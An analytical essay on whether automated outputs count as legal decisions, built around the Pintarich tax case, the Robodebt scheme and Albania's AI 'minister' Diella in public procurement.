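In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and an officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, took on the request. After talking to Pintarich and his accountant, Celantano typed some information into a computer template, which generated a letter dated 8 December 2014. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, which it described as a payout figure that included estimated interest.

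Celantano had meant only to agree a date for paying the tax while the office considered the interest. He did not read the letter before it went out, and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* reports that the system did not allow him to change the text. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the office told him that it would cancel only a small part of the interest.

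Celantano had the legal power to cancel all of it. Parliament had given that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, and it had reached Celantano through delegation and authorisation. He thought that a more senior officer had to approve any cancellation above $75,000. His case resembles that of the priest who could marry a couple but had instructions not to, except that Celantano mistook a limit on his permission for a limit on his power.

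Pintarich argued that the letter had already used up the power to decide about his interest, leaving no power to make the 2016 decision. The outcome therefore depended on whether the letter was, or recorded, a decision.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. They accepted that this result might seem unfair.

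Justice Kerr dissented. He would have looked at whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had authority and sent a letter that looked like an answer to the request. If $m$ is the officer's conclusion, $\ell$ the letter, $o$ the fact that an authorised officer issued it in the normal course of work, and $r$ the cancellation of the interest, the two sides applied roughly these counts-as rules:

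$$\{m,\ell\}\rightarrow r \;\;\text{(majority)} \qquad\qquad \{\ell,o\}\rightarrow r \;\;\text{(Kerr)}$$

Kerr's best argument is that the law already separates decisions from intentions. A court order is a decision even if the judge meant to order something else, and there are procedures for correcting it. Kerr thought the office would be in the same position if Celantano had dictated a letter, a typist had changed it by mistake, and he had signed it without reading it. He also objected to letting an agency renounce a decision on the ground that its officer had meant something other than what it sent. The recipient can read what the agency sent, but evidence of what the officer meant would come mainly from someone who works for the agency.

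The majority's position has some merit, because under Kerr's rule a badly worded template could result in the loss of several hundred thousand dollars of public money that nobody had chosen to give away. But the rule would not have made every such mistake permanent. An agency could still have corrected a mistake if it justified the change as a correction. The tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, open to correction because of the error, but it chose not to.

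Pintarich lost and had to pay the tax office's legal costs. The High Court refused permission to appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). Pintarich therefore bore most of the cost of the mistake, despite having the least control over the template. Kerr pointed out that the bank might also suffer, since it had relied on the letter when it lent money.

The majority thought that such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr was sceptical, given how much officials now rely on automated systems. Neither side had figures on how often it happens. Measuring that would require checking a random sample of letters against what the officers intended. Court cases are not a reliable measure, because a taxpayer with a few hundred dollars at stake would probably not have gone to the Federal Court.

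### The law on automated decisions

The majority's test is harder to apply when no official considers a matter at all. Read literally, it implies that a fully automated system never makes decisions. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, uses the case to ask whether traditional administrative law is still fit for purpose.

As a result, an agency might disown a generous automated letter, as the tax office did, or send a harsh one and then argue that there was no decision for a court to review. The majority left room to avoid the second result by accepting that their general description of a decision might not apply to every issue. In Robodebt, the courts readily treated automated debt assessments as decisions open to challenge.

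Parliament can settle the question by adding a counts-as rule. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Such a rule gives a program the institutional power that the majority's test would otherwise deny it, but it doesn't create a duty to decide correctly or require a person to explain a wrong decision.

To meet those further needs, the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services. People would have a clear way to seek review, departmental websites would explain in plain language how automation is used, and business rules and algorithms would be published so that independent experts could examine them. The Commission also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. If Robodebt's rules had been published, anyone who knew how casual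 workers earn their money could have seen the problem with its averaging.

The government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (April 2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney wrote that nothing had changed. She warned that the government was introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability support that people had little capacity to override.

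A new law would also have to define what it covers. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* defines the term to include systems that make a final decision, recommend one to an official, or automate part of the fact-finding. Robodebt would clearly fall within this definition. The program that produced Pintarich's letter might not, because it only turned an officer's entries into text. A framework limited to systems that decide cases could therefore exclude the kind of program that caused his problem.

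We cannot conclude that the proposed framework would have stopped Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission makes a narrower claim about other reforms, which the government has already carried out. It thinks that requiring clearer legal advice in budget proposals and better cooperation with the Ombudsman should be sufficient to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct. That is a sensible judgment, but the case cannot test it. Officials already had legal advice in 2014 and a duty to be honest in 2015, and we cannot know whether stricter requirements would have changed what they did. Comparing similar schemes with and without the new requirements would provide better evidence, but governments rarely introduce reforms in a way that allows this.

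### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Robodebt and the tax office's template had ordinary names and did routine work. Albania gave a program one of the highest titles in government, but what power came with the title is much less clear.

Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the country's portal for public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the minister for public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. He promised that ministers would no longer control tenders and that tenders would become completely free of corruption (MercoPress, 2025). The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and legal experts wanted the government to clarify Diella's official status.

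According to the Tirana Times (2025), Article 3 of the president's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella. This formal arrangement fits Chopra and Singh's view that people or organisations should be accountable for what software does. The title "minister" is therefore misleading if it suggests that Diella can take responsibility independently of the prime minister.

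A person's responsibility for Diella does not give Diella a power of its own. Rama publicly gave Diella the goal of clean tenders, but it would also need a rule that makes its output count as awarding a contract to have delegated power in Boella and van der Torre's sense. Without such a rule, Diella can only assist the people who award contracts.

The available evidence suggests that Diella assists officials. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government would not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella. An undated announcement from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the economy minister's target of bringing artificial intelligence into procurement by the autumn of the following year. If this was still a target, officials were presumably still making and signing the awards.

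By mid-November 2026, Diella had appeared in a video to present a new model of centralised purchasing. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes the model as a reform to increase transparency. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama had also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to join Diella in the new system. Presenting a reform is a spokesperson's job, and neither the video nor the announcement establishes that either program can bind the state.

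Diella itself cannot take bribes, because a program has no use for money, but the people who choose its criteria, enter its data, maintain its software and decide whether to follow its advice can. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, states that the Albanian agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. An investigation does not prove guilt, and neither allegation establishes that Diella itself has produced a corrupt recommendation.

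There is still a reasonable case for using software here, because standard checks could leave officials less room to favour their friends and a reliable record of each step would make favouritism easier to detect. Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert quoted by MIR Online, considers the idea worth exploring if it helps reduce corruption. Those benefits don't depend on calling the program a minister. Testing them would require data on actual tenders, such as how many firms bid, what the state paid and how often losing bidders won an appeal.

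A losing bidder would first need to know which act to appeal against. Suppose Diella ranked the bids and an official with the power to award the contract signed the top one without reading the others. If an Albanian court took the Australian majority's approach to Pintarich's letter, it would have to work out whether the official had given the matter enough thought for the signature to count as a decision. On Kerr's approach, the signature would probably count, and the bidder could go straight to challenging the ranking.
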